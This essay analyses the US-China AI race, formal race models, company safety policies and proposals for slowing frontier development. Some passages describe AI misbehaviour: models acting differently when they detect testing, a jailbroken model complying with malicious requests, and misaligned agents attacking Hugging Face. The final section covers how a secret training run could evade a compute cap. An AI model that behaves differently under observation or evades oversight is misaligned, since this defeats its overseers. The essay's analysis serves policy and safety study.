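Their argument becomes inconsistent when the same people say that every month counts, because that claim is about the race to superintelligence. Selling H200s to China sets the US back in that race by helping a rival train better models. Slogans such as Trump's "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which Rendall and colleagues quote, make the switch between races hard to notice because they fit either one.

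In November 2025, Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, used the China argument against state AI laws while his company was seeking to sell China better chips than China could make itself. After the White House blocked sales of Nvidia's B30A chip to China, he told the Financial Times that China "will win" the AI race. He cited cheap Chinese electricity and the prospect of "50 new regulations" from American states, according to The Decoder's *U.S. blocks Nvidia’s downsized AI chip*.

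Someone who believes in the race to superintelligence could still support chip sales as a long-term strategy, giving up a little of the US lead now to keep China dependent on American chips later. But this depends on when superintelligence arrives, and it is hard to find a date that justifies both selling the chips and refusing a month of testing. If it comes by 2028, Chinese chip factories will still be far behind, and the chips sold in 2026 will matter much more than any delay to Huawei. If it comes in the late 2030s, Chinese independence is a serious concern, but a month of testing on a model released in 2026 is not.

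A more modest defence is that the administration was balancing several aims. It sold an older chip, kept the newest ones back, and wanted materials from China in return. Governments often make such trades, and this one may have been sensible. But an official who will give up part of the lead for supply-chain materials, or for better relations with Beijing, has accepted that the lead is one interest among several. That official can't reject a safety rule merely because it would shrink the lead, and has to show that the added safety is worth less than the materials were.

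None of this refutes the China argument. People who oppose both chip sales and safety rules are consistent, and a safety rule could shrink the US lead even if the administration's chip sales shrink it too. If Washington enforces the November rule and Congress adds a ban, the inconsistency will largely disappear. The United States would also have a longer lead, so it could more easily spend a few weeks on testing.

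## Does racing raise the risk of catastrophe?

The main reply to the China argument is that racing makes a catastrophe more likely, whoever wins. Developers who fear being overtaken spend less time on safety, their rivals do the same, and the winner builds a more dangerous system than anyone wanted. Researchers' mathematical models support much of this reply, but they also show when a country that held back alone would gain nothing.

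### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

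A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards that rival. At an enmity of 0 it doesn't mind who wins, and at an enmity of 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by ∆. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can win only by choosing a safety level below s − ∆. Winning that way is worth just under s − ∆ to the runner-up, since that is its chance of avoiding disaster. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The runner-up will therefore try to win whenever

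s − ∆ > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > ∆/e.

The leader can't set its safety level above ∆/e, its lead divided by the enmity, without losing the race, and it has no reason to set it lower. Its safety level is therefore ∆/e, up to a maximum of 1.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. Halving the enmity to 0.25 doubles the safety level to 0.8 and cuts the chance of disaster to 20%. Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, but in their derivation the runner-up's enmity, not the leader's own, limits the leader's safety level. If an American developer led China, its safety level would therefore depend on how much Beijing feared an American victory.

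In this model, the size of the lead is the leader's head start divided by the time complete safety would take. If complete safety would take a year, a six-month head start counts as 0.5. If it would take three months, the same head start counts as 2, and the leader can make its AI completely safe and still be ahead, however hostile its rival is. Nobody knows how long it would take to make a very capable AI safe, so the American lead has no reliable value in the model.

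Opponents of safety rules can use the same model. Suppose that, in the example with a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, a law requires only the leader to choose a safety level of at least 0.5. The rival can now win with a safety level just under 0.3. That gives it an expected payoff of almost 0.3, compared with 0.25 if it lets the leader win. So the rival wins, and the chance of disaster rises from 60% to about 70%. A law that required 0.8 of the leader alone would also make the leader lose, but the rival could then win with a safety level just under 0.6, which would cut the chance of disaster to about 40%. If the law required 0.8 of both teams, the leader would win and the chance of disaster would be 20%.

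This is a stronger version of the China argument than its advocates have offered, because the rule both makes the leader lose the race and makes the world less safe. But the argument holds only if the rule requires more safety than the leader can provide and still win. A rule that required 0.4 or less would have no effect, because the leader would choose that much anyway. The published estimates of what the state laws cost suggest that those laws require no more than the leader would choose, but a long compulsory hold on all of a developer's work might require more.

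### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also ask what happens when more teams compete. They assume capabilities fall at random between 0 and µ, so a larger µ makes skill matter more relative to cutting corners. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each of n teams has a 1/n chance of winning. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises that chance by about ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e, where s is the level of safety and e is the enmity between teams. But the cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster if the team wins, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The gain and the loss balance when s = µ/(en), so safety falls as the number of teams grows.

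The table gives the chance of disaster from the paper's formulas when µ is 2.

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In this table, the race is more dangerous, or about as dangerous, when teams know more. A team that knows only its own capability cuts corners when that capability is low, so the winner cuts corners only if every team is weak, which is unlikely. When all capabilities are public, the winner cuts corners whenever the runner-up is close behind, which happens much more often. But when skill matters little and enmity is low, the race can be safer with public capabilities than when each team knows only its own. And when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters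 a lot, adding teams can slightly reduce the risk, because a larger field is less likely to have a weak winner.

The AI race is closest to the last column, since developers publish their test scores and outside bodies soon check them. On this model, news like the report that Kimi K3 had "erased America's AI lead" tempts a leader to cut corners on safety. But hiding results isn't an obvious remedy, since Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy makes it harder for teams to build the trust they would need for an agreement.

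### When luck matters

In the Armstrong model the highest score always wins, but real research involves luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add it with a formula in which state 1's chance of winning is

e^(m·k₁) / (e^(m·k₁) + e^(m·k₂)).

Here k₁ and k₂ are the two states' scores, m is the decisiveness of the race, and e is the mathematical constant 2.718, not enmity. If state 1 is ahead by 0.1, its chance of winning is about 53% when m is 1 and more than 99% when m is 50. As m grows without limit, the leader's safety again becomes its lead divided by enmity.

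They found that more decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety can then greatly improve a state's chance of winning. They also qualified the earlier finding about information. States that learn each other's capabilities may discover that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and cut corners on safety. In one set of simulations with an enmity of 0.9, public information was safer until decisiveness (m) reached about 6, and private information was safer above that. They expect decisiveness to be high when a new technology is a version of an existing one. This fits frontier AI fairly well, because developers have made much of their progress by applying more compute to known methods. A race to automate AI research might be less predictable.

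They illustrate the model with cases from the Cold War. In 1957 the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles and could have hundreds as early as 1959. The United States rushed to build its own, and in 1961 it learned it had 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's four. Fear of a rival's progress also drove the Manhattan Project. Einstein later said he "would have done nothing for the bomb" if he had known Germany would fail to build one. Americans may be repeating the mistake if Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh is right that they have exaggerated China's wish to reach superintelligence first.

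These cases show that states misjudge their rivals and speed up as a result. They are much weaker evidence that states cut safety, which the model requires. The Manhattan Project is the closest match. The physicist Edward Teller feared that a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere, and privately urged the government to delay for more calculations and tests. But before they tested the bomb, his colleagues calculated that ignition was improbable, although some remained worried.

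Emery-Xu and colleagues consider a race in which the loser's technology can also cause a disaster, as a less advanced AI model could. Each state then chooses less safety, because it bears the full burden of its own precautions while its rival enjoys part of the benefit. If both states' precautions matter equally, enmity is 0.9 and neither state knows its own capability, each chooses only 55% as much safety as it would if only the winner's precautions mattered (unless it would have chosen complete safety in both cases). In this model, American caution would still be useful if China were reckless, but the danger from the loser's technology leads both states to take too few precautions.

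### RAND's prisoner's dilemma

RAND, an American policy research organisation, has modelled the choice between racing and caution more directly. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), two countries each choose between developing AGI at a baseline pace and accelerating by giving less priority to reducing risk. The country that gets there first receives A, and the other receives a smaller amount, B. If either accelerates, both lose an amount, c, which represents the risk of catastrophe. If both make the same choice, they have equal chances of winning. If only one accelerates, the cautious one wins with probability x, which is less than a half.

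A country that accelerates against a cautious rival therefore gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) and loses c. If A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.3, the gain is 0.2 × 80, or 16. The table shows what one country can expect when the shared loss c is 10 and when it is 30.

| Its own choice | Its rival's choice | Payoff if the cost is 10 | Payoff if the cost is 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Baseline | 60 | 60 |
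| Accelerate | Baseline | 66 | 46 |
| Baseline | Accelerate | 34 | 14 |
| Accelerate | Accelerate | 50 | 30 |

When the cost is 10, each country does better by accelerating, whatever its rival does. Both accelerate and get 50 each, although they would have got 60 each by being cautious. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and any agreement to be cautious would be hard to keep. When the cost is 30, a country does better by being cautious if its rival is cautious. If its rival accelerates, it does better by accelerating, which gets it 30 instead of 14. Each country's best choice therefore depends on what it expects the other to do.

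Anyone who thinks superintelligence could kill everyone should put c very high, and so should not see the race as a prisoner's dilemma. The dilemma describes people who think the prize is larger than the danger. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post, also rejects the label. Another RAND study, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), likewise finds that adding existential and systemic risks to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

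But the table also supports the China argument, because a country never gains by being cautious alone. That result follows from the model's assumption that one country's racing creates all the risk and a second racer adds none, which Abraham and colleagues list as a limitation. If each racer adds to the danger, the answer can change. Suppose the danger subtracts 30 from a country's payoff when one country accelerates and 60 when both do. Against an accelerating rival, a country would then get 0 by accelerating and 14 by holding back. In general, a country should hold back against an accelerating rival if its own racing would add more to the danger than to its expected advantage. In this example, racing would add 30 to the danger and 16 to the advantage.

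The disagreement about whether one country should hold back while its rival races depends on how much risk a second racer adds. If a catastrophe depends on whoever first reaches superintelligence, a second racer changes the risk mainly by making the other hurry. If many AI systems could each escape control or help someone make a weapon, every additional careless developer adds risk. The rules now in force in the United States mostly address this second kind of danger, so the case for adopting them unilaterally is stronger than the case for unilaterally halting frontier development.

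Abraham and colleagues then let the countries choose repeatedly until one of them develops AGI. Each can now promise caution and threaten to accelerate permanently if the other breaks its word. The threat works best when AGI probably won't arrive for many rounds and cautious development brings large benefits in the meantime. If AGI could arrive in the next round, there may be no later round in which to punish a country that cheats. Cooperation also requires that each country can see what the other is doing.

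### Is a race self-defeating?

Three papers go beyond abstract payoffs and argue that a race to superintelligence would be against the interests of the countries taking part. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that the belief driving such a race, that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, also implies that racing is dangerous. If the belief is true, rivals have good reason to use force to stop a country from building superintelligence. A system powerful enough to defeat a nuclear state would also be very dangerous if its makers lost control of it. Even if they kept control, whoever commanded it might be able to overthrow democracy at home.

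This argument is effective against people who speak of permanent dominance, because it starts from their own belief. It has little bearing on David Sacks's worry about Huawei's share of the world market, since countries are unlikely to start a war over chip sales. A government that shares the fear also still faces a difficult problem if its rival refuses to stop, because superintelligence could be terrible for whoever builds it and even worse in an enemy's hands.

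In *Against Racing to AGI* (2025), Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the winner of a race could dominate the losers for long, partly because spies could steal what it had built. They argue that a race would leave less time and fewer resources for safety research and would encourage secrecy. They think international cooperation is a better way to get most of the benefits of racing.

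Their doubts about lasting dominance make racing look less worthwhile, but they also make *The Manhattan Trap* less persuasive, because rivals would have less reason to go to war over a short-lived advantage. The two papers work best as answers to different opponents. The case for caution would also be weaker if models were easy to steal, since a rival could take a carefully developed model and strip out its safeguards.

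Rendall and colleagues combine these arguments into a "triple risk". A country that races could be overtaken, trigger a war, or lose control of AI. They attribute the risk of losing control to how developers train AI. A developer can reward a model for doing what it wants, but many different goals could produce the same behaviour, and the model's goals may become apparent only when circumstances change. Frontier models can often tell when they are being tested, and sometimes behave differently as a result. Racing leaves developers less time to find out how a model will behave outside tests.

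Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts in which 40% of AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. But they also quote a 2023 review that found it hard to be very confident either that such systems pose a large existential risk or that they pose none. They argue that so large a possible loss deserves attention even if it is unlikely. That is reasonable, but it can't show how much speed a country should give up, because a Chinese victory would also be a large and uncertain loss.

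Of the three risks, being overtaken is the weakest reply to the China argument, because advocates of speed also fear it and see it as the reason to go faster. Rendall and colleagues can answer that an American sprint might persuade China to join a race it isn't yet in. However, their evidence of China's restraint is better for 2025 than for later, and Chinese companies already have commercial reasons to follow the Americans closely. Two of the three researchers also wrote *Against Racing to AGI*, so the papers aren't independent support for each other.

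### Would a race start a war?

States have sometimes attacked a rival before it became too strong to fight. A country that saw another about to reach superintelligence might consider sabotaging its rival's computers or bombing its data centres for the same reason. Taiwan would be an obvious flashpoint because China claims it and it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that a country would attack a rival's AI programme. Superintelligence doesn't exist yet, and leaders may dismiss it as science fiction. A cyberattack might not stop a large programme, and the two countries with the most advanced programmes both have nuclear weapons. It is hard to imagine either country risking nuclear war over work that looks harmless from outside. Rendall and colleagues think the danger would grow if one country could see that its rival's AI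 systems were rapidly improving themselves, noting that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba.

Leaders who think superintelligence is a fantasy won't attack to prevent it, so a preventive war over AI looks unlikely at present. But as Rendall and colleagues point out, the same leaders will also underestimate the risk of losing control. A preventive war is more plausible after an alarming demonstration, and a race would make such a demonstration more likely to come as a surprise.

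A race could also cause a war that nobody planned. Governments could put AI into their command systems to save time in a crisis, and a weaker nuclear power might even let software decide when to launch. Rendall and colleagues cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent. AI is harder to count than missiles, so each side could overestimate its own strength. Either side might also fear that the other's AI could find its submarines or shoot down its missiles. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures would defeat such attempts, but a government that wasn't sure of this could still be quicker to fire.

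Fearon's essay appears in a RAND collection, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), whose contributors disagree. Sarah Kreps argues that developing AGI faster could make relations between the great powers more stable, while Miles Brundage warns that unbridled competition invites disaster. AI could make relations more stable by giving leaders better information and helping them monitor agreements. But it would have to be reliable, and the other side would have to trust it, which is hard to achieve in a hurry.

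### Have companies loosened their safeguards?

The clearest example of this is Anthropic, which had promised to pause development if it did not have adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company dropped this promise in a new version of its safety policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

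This is close to what Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts, since the company's caution now depends on the size of its lead. Anthropic's leaders have been among the industry's most outspoken about catastrophic risk, which makes the change especially striking. They could reasonably defend it by saying that a careful company that stops alone leaves the frontier to less careful ones. This is the China argument applied to any competing company, Chinese or not.

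The change shows that competition weakened a promise, but it is less clear whether this made Anthropic's models more dangerous. Anthropic and OpenAI paused some of their training later that year despite close competition. But they did so after something had gone wrong, whereas Anthropic's original promise was meant to stop development before an accident.

Governments can loosen safeguards too, as US officials did when they shortened the window for voluntary federal testing to meet industry concerns. Eric Schmidt, who told Congress in 2021 that America must win the AI competition, has warned about where this could lead. In a 2025 paper with Dan Hendrycks and Alexandr Wang, which Rendall and colleagues quote, he wrote that officials might accept a "double-digit risk of losing control" if the alternative was to lag behind a rival. They called a race in which several powers did this "global Russian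 roulette". No government has openly accepted such a gamble, so the warning is about how officials might reason and isn't evidence that they already do.

### Two objections

All these models rest on the assumption that safety slows development. Abraham and colleagues concede that this could be wrong, because hasty development could cause accidents and a public backlash that slow the country down. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 fit this possibility. Abiri goes further, arguing that clear rules help developers by reducing uncertainty about who is liable when something goes wrong. But much of the research he draws on is about environmental rules, and a car maker that must cut emissions has a clearer task than a developer that must show its model won't deceive people.

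The race models and the China argument both depend on safety precautions slowing developers down. If they don't, racing gives developers no reason to skip them, and safety rules can't hand China the lead. The premise is probably true only of the more demanding precautions, such as months of testing on a finished model.

Critics can also object, surely rightly, that American companies would race each other without China. They compete for the same customers, investors and researchers, and Google's co-founder Sergey Brin urged his AI team in 2025 to work 60-hour weeks to win the race to AGI. RAND's model leaves out this competition because it treats each country as a single player that directs its companies. In the Armstrong model, with µ at 2, an enmity of 1 and no team knowing any team's capability, including its own, removing one of six equal teams lowers the chance of disaster only from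 67% to 60%. If five American companies and one Chinese company were racing on those terms, most of the danger would remain after China dropped out.

This weakens the claim that talk about China is what makes AI development dangerous. It also gives Congress a reason to act without waiting for Beijing, since a law can stop American companies from cutting safety to compete with each other even if it can't bind a Chinese developer. A company that fears losing customers to an American rival could accept a precaution more easily if that rival had to take it too. Competition from the Chinese developer would still limit how much the precaution could slow American companies down. But with a lead of several months over that developer, they could accept considerably more delay together than any of them could alone with an American competitor only weeks behind.

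## Would an American lead, or a deal with China, make advanced AI safer?

If a lead of several months allows American companies to be somewhat cautious, a longer lead should allow them to be more so. Some people who fear a catastrophe have concluded that the United States should get further ahead of China and use part of that lead to work on safety. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued for this in 2024, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has argued for versions of it since. They agree with David Sacks that a Chinese lead would be dangerous, but they think the American lead is what allows companies to be cautious.

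### What would a Chinese lead cost?

Anthropic's *2028*, a policy paper from May 2026, sets out the main harms, the first of which is entrenched authoritarian rule. Repression has always needed many people to carry it out, and powerful AI could do much of their work. Anthropic points to Xinjiang, where Chinese security agencies use facial recognition, biometric data and communications surveillance, and to China's sale of such technology to other autocrats. Aschenbrenner went further and warned that a dictator with robot police and perfectly loyal AI might never lose power.

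Xinjiang is good evidence that the Communist Party would use better AI for repression, but it gives little reason to think an American lead would stop it. The security agencies built much of the surveillance system there before ChatGPT existed, and a government that trails by a year gets each new tool a year later. Other autocrats don't need the best model. In Anthropic's own scenario for a bad 2028, China wins foreign customers with second-tier models that are cheap and good enough. An American lead would delay these harms, and it would prevent them only if it lasted.

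The second harm is military. Anthropic says the Chinese armed forces already buy commercial AI, including DeepSeek models that coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles, and that a regime could deploy a new capability in "weeks, not years". The purchases are plausible, but the speed is a guess, and the American military's slow adoption of new technology counts against it. In January 2025 Amodei argued that China would have the advantage even if both countries had equally good AI. ArnoldIT's *A Case for Export Controls in the Wake of Deepseek Kerfuffle* (2025) quotes his reasoning that China could direct more talent and money to military uses and, with its industrial base, take a commanding lead in "everything".

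Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that America can't simply stop while China continues, but calls the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks how a small advantage in models becomes military domination, and why manufacturing, energy, logistics and alliances are left out. Amodei's argument is open to this objection because it relies on Chinese factories, which would remain even if American models were a year ahead. Amodei can reply that AI will speed up research on weapons and chips enough to outweigh the factories, but that is only a forecast.

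The evidence that a lead matters is strongest for hacking. If a Chinese company had built Anthropic's Mythos Preview first, the Chinese Communist Party would have had first use of a system that finds software flaws and chains them into attacks. Firefox's developers, who had access to the model, fixed more security bugs in April 2026 than in all of 2025, so a lead of a few months clearly matters here, whoever has it. Mythos Preview is also the best example so far of a company using its lead to improve safety, since Anthropic gave it to selected partners in April so that defenders could use it first.

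Anthropic also argues that Chinese developers take fewer precautions. By its count, only three of the 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results as of 2025, and none had reported on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. It cites a CAISI test in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of malicious requests when testers used a common technique for defeating safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. These findings are real evidence about misuse but weaker evidence about loss of control. American companies have had the worst publicly known loss-of-control incidents because they have the most capable systems.

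Bauschard finally asks why we should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to sweep aside factories and armies. Some Chinese researchers raise a similar question about the companies. ChinaTalk's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* reports that Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher, wrote in September 2026 that he especially did not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI, and compared the prospect to Hitler getting the atomic bomb first. ChinaTalk calls the comparison abhorrent, but commenters on Chinese technology sites overwhelmingly supported Liu, and they find an American lead as threatening as Amodei finds a Chinese one.

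### Aschenbrenner's "healthy lead"

Aschenbrenner made his case in *Situational Awareness*, a long essay published in June 2024. Rendall and colleagues cite it among the works arguing that a state could take over the world by reaching superintelligence first. Aschenbrenner expected AI systems to take over AI research within a few years and then compress perhaps a decade of progress into a year or less. Developers would have to make each new generation of models safe before it helped build the next, with very little time to study it.

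The size of a developer's lead determines how long it can pause to deal with safety problems. Aschenbrenner contrasted a lead of a year or two with a lead of a month or two. A developer that is 24 months ahead can stop for six months when something looks wrong and still be 18 months ahead, while one that is two months ahead would fall behind, and so will be tempted to trust a system it doesn't understand. In his view a close race was the worst outcome for safety, and a "healthy lead" would let the leader use part of it to slow down.

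He thought America was on course to waste its lead because its companies guarded their secrets badly. He wanted them to protect their research and model weights from Chinese spies, and he expected the government to eventually run the project. His argument therefore applies to a country that has already secured its laboratories. Measured leads in late 2026 were six to seven months, much closer to his bad case than his good one.

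### Amodei's path to pacing

Amodei's October 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace" was mostly about what AI could do for health, science and prosperity. In it, he also proposed that a coalition of democracies secure its chip supply, scale up quickly and keep chips and chip-making equipment from its adversaries. The coalition would use its strength as a threat and offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that joined. He hoped a temporary lead could become a lasting one, and he didn't ask anyone to slow down.

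Amodei then argued for export controls on chips. *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage*, a Wall Street Journal article he wrote with the former White House official Matt Pottinger in January 2025, predicted that by 2027 AI would probably be smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields. After DeepSeek's success later that month, Amodei wrote that the controls were "even more existentially important" than a week earlier.

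Dario Amodei gradually added domestic rules to his proposals. His essay "The Adolescence of Technology" appeared in January 2026. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity* (Kahn, 2026) recommended it more for its remedies than its warnings. Quartz summarised those remedies as transparency laws, mandatory disclosures and no chip sales to China, meant to buy time without freezing progress. In June he again proposed a coalition of democracies that would share supply chains and shut adversaries out. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* called this the most striking part of his worldview.

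In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) asked for a slowdown for two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents could do. He feared that within six to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over much of the internet. In 2023 he had thought a pause made little sense because nobody knew what to do with the extra time. He compared studying the models of that period for signs of deception to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026 researchers had models worth studying, and he believed that "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk.

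Under his three-step plan, companies would give outside evaluators access like an employee's, companies in democracies would agree on common standards and limits, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports his condition that any slowdown must not let Beijing overtake the United States and its allies, and that he wanted limits on chips and chip-making equipment, better protection against model theft and measures against distillation.

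On 30 November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed a federal law. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) lists its main provisions: risk assessments before a company trains a model or uses it internally, independent tests with government power to block a model, embedded evaluators, and safety thresholds that a company must meet before advancing further. The new element was a required wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new frontier model for research on its successors. Anthropic already waits 14 days, except for safety work. It had also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks and paused general releases of new frontier models.

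thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, summarises his answer to the China argument. America has other ways to slow China down, has to weigh the Chinese threat against the need to be safe, and is far enough ahead to afford reasonable precautions. Amodei backs three bills on chip controls, among them the AI OVERWATCH Act. He still rejects a full stop, because authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great and he believes companies can build it safely. thezvi wants to know whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every country. Only the first of his three reasons would disappear if China joined, so he probably wouldn't.

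### When would anyone spend the lead?

Amodei wants an extra year or two for caution, but he estimates that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Using up the whole lead would therefore give him a year at best. Anthropic hopes, in *2028*, that tighter controls could produce a lead of 12 to 24 months, which would allow a year or two of caution but leave no lead afterward. Amodei accepts that the lead limits how much democracies can slow down, as Kumari notes in *AI slow down* (2026).

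In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project argues that making the risk from advanced AI very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than an American lead could provide. If he is right, a lead of any realistic size would allow time for better precautions but not for a solution.

Most versions of the argument also don't say when the US should give up some of its lead to make AI safer. Aschenbrenner would do so if necessary, but he didn't specify what would trigger it. In Anthropic's good scenario for 2028, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead "and the lead is growing", but the lead would shrink if the US were giving it up for safety. Anthropic also rejects the idea of a finish line and describes an ongoing contest, so there is no date after which the US could safely give up its lead.

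Since September, Amodei's answer has been to start now. The six-week training delay uses up between an eighth and a quarter of the lead he describes if none of the time is recovered. A waiting period of 60 to 90 days would reduce the lead by less than it appears to, because the company could keep using the previous model for research. But the wait would recur with every generation. If a company needed three months to build each new model and then had to wait another three before using it for research, the cycle would take twice as long, and a Chinese rival with no waiting period would gain ground each time.

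Even a two-year American lead over China might not persuade an American company to pause if another was a few weeks behind it. Anthropic no longer promises to pause if it lacks a significant lead. Amodei concedes that some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and need government support.

The current government has shown no wish to give up any of the lead. Trump rejected the September proposal, and an official who won't give up a month when the lead is six months has no obvious reason to give one up when it is 18. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that the Democrats who take over Congress in January 2027 could push through a law, but Trump could veto it. A policy of extending the lead now and using it later may therefore only extend the lead. Someone who holds this middle position should want the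 rules and the chip controls in the same law, so that the extra months come with an obligation to use them.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that a commercial race to the bottom is dangerous, but points out that Amodei's company is winning the race he wants to slow and is preparing to sell shares to the public. A limit that keeps everyone in their current position benefits whoever is ahead. Beijing makes the same complaint about American calls for limits.

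### Talks between Washington and Beijing

Under an agreement, neither country would have to use up a lead to be cautious, because both would slow down together. "Pacing the frontier" is the title of a July 2026 letter, and Amodei's September essay links to the website of that name. In Amodei's version, pacing doesn't mean halting training. The letter didn't bind any government, and the first official step came two months later.

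In September 2026, after Trump hosted Xi Jinping on a state visit, the White House announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Beijing called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to the Express Tribune's account of the Chinese statement. Axios reported that the next exchange was due by November. At the end of November, Amodei applauded the hotline and the encouragement to cooperate further, but neither step requires anyone to limit training. A hotline is still worth having if a swarm of AI agents can attack companies in another country. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963 and signed their first treaty limiting missiles nine years later.

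The talks weaken one claim in Anthropic's paper, that the prospects for engagement are best when America has a large lead. Beijing agreed to them when the measured gap was about six months, half the low end of Anthropic's target range. A larger lead might give Washington more to bargain with, but it might equally convince Chinese leaders that they were in the race after all.

### What Beijing says it wants

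China set out its formal position in its Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023. The initiative called for AI to remain under human control, for every country to have an equal right to develop it, and for talks within the United Nations on an international body to govern it. It opposed exclusive blocs, technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures", chiefly meaning American export controls. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation.

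The Global Times, a Chinese party newspaper, rejected Amodei's plan as an attempt to curb China's development, uphold American "monopolistic hegemony" and shut China out of global governance, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The newspaper doesn't speak formally for the government, but its complaint closely matches the 2023 initiative.

Beijing's position leaves room for talks about accidents and human control. But it conflicts with Amodei's terms, which would have China accept limits while the United States keeps its chip controls. An agreement for both countries to slow down from where they are now would also leave China behind. To get such an agreement, Washington would probably have to offer something Beijing values. The obvious candidate is chips, but supplying them would shorten the lead that Amodei wants to protect.

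### Could anyone check?

Amodei argues that embedded evaluators make any promise to slow down verifiable. He compares them to the supervisors that banking regulators sometimes place inside banks, and gives METR, an American organisation that tests AI models, as an example. The comparison works within one country, but Beijing is unlikely to accept an American organisation's word about Anthropic, and Washington would trust a Chinese inspector at DeepSeek even less. Rival governments would also have far more to hide than American companies, which, thezvi reports, have already given evaluators less than full employee access, partly to protect their intellectual property.

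Lifland lists several plans for an international deal, including a November 2025 proposal from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction from AI. Under the proposal, a coalition led by the United States and China would cap the compute used in training, track AI chips and check what they are being used for.

How well this would work depends on where the cap is set. An H100 is about 3.2 times as fast as the A100 in Heim and Koessler's calculation, so about 6,300 H100s could complete a run of 10^26 operations in six months. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The table compares that number with what secret six-month runs would need, assuming 1.4 kilowatts of electricity per chip, including cooling and other equipment.

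| Size of the secret run | H100 chips needed | Share of smuggled stock | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 operations | 6,300 | 1% | 9 megawatts |
| 10^27 operations | 63,000 | 10% | 90 megawatts |
| 10^28 operations | 630,000 | 95% | 880 megawatts |

Chips run well below their rated speed in real training, so a country breaking the deal would need two or three times as many chips as the rated speed implies, or more time. Even so, it could hide a run of 10^26 operations in an ordinary industrial building. A run a hundred times larger would draw about as much power as a nuclear reactor produces, and satellites and electricity records would probably reveal it. Inspectors could therefore enforce a cap set near the size of the largest runs much more easily than a low one.

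Chip counts are much less useful for policing Amodei's waiting period. A model designing its successor uses the same chips as a model answering customers, and from outside both look like a busy data centre, so an inspector would need to see the work itself. This makes the waiting period the hardest limit to verify from a distance, and it is also the limit that matters most if AI research speeds itself up.

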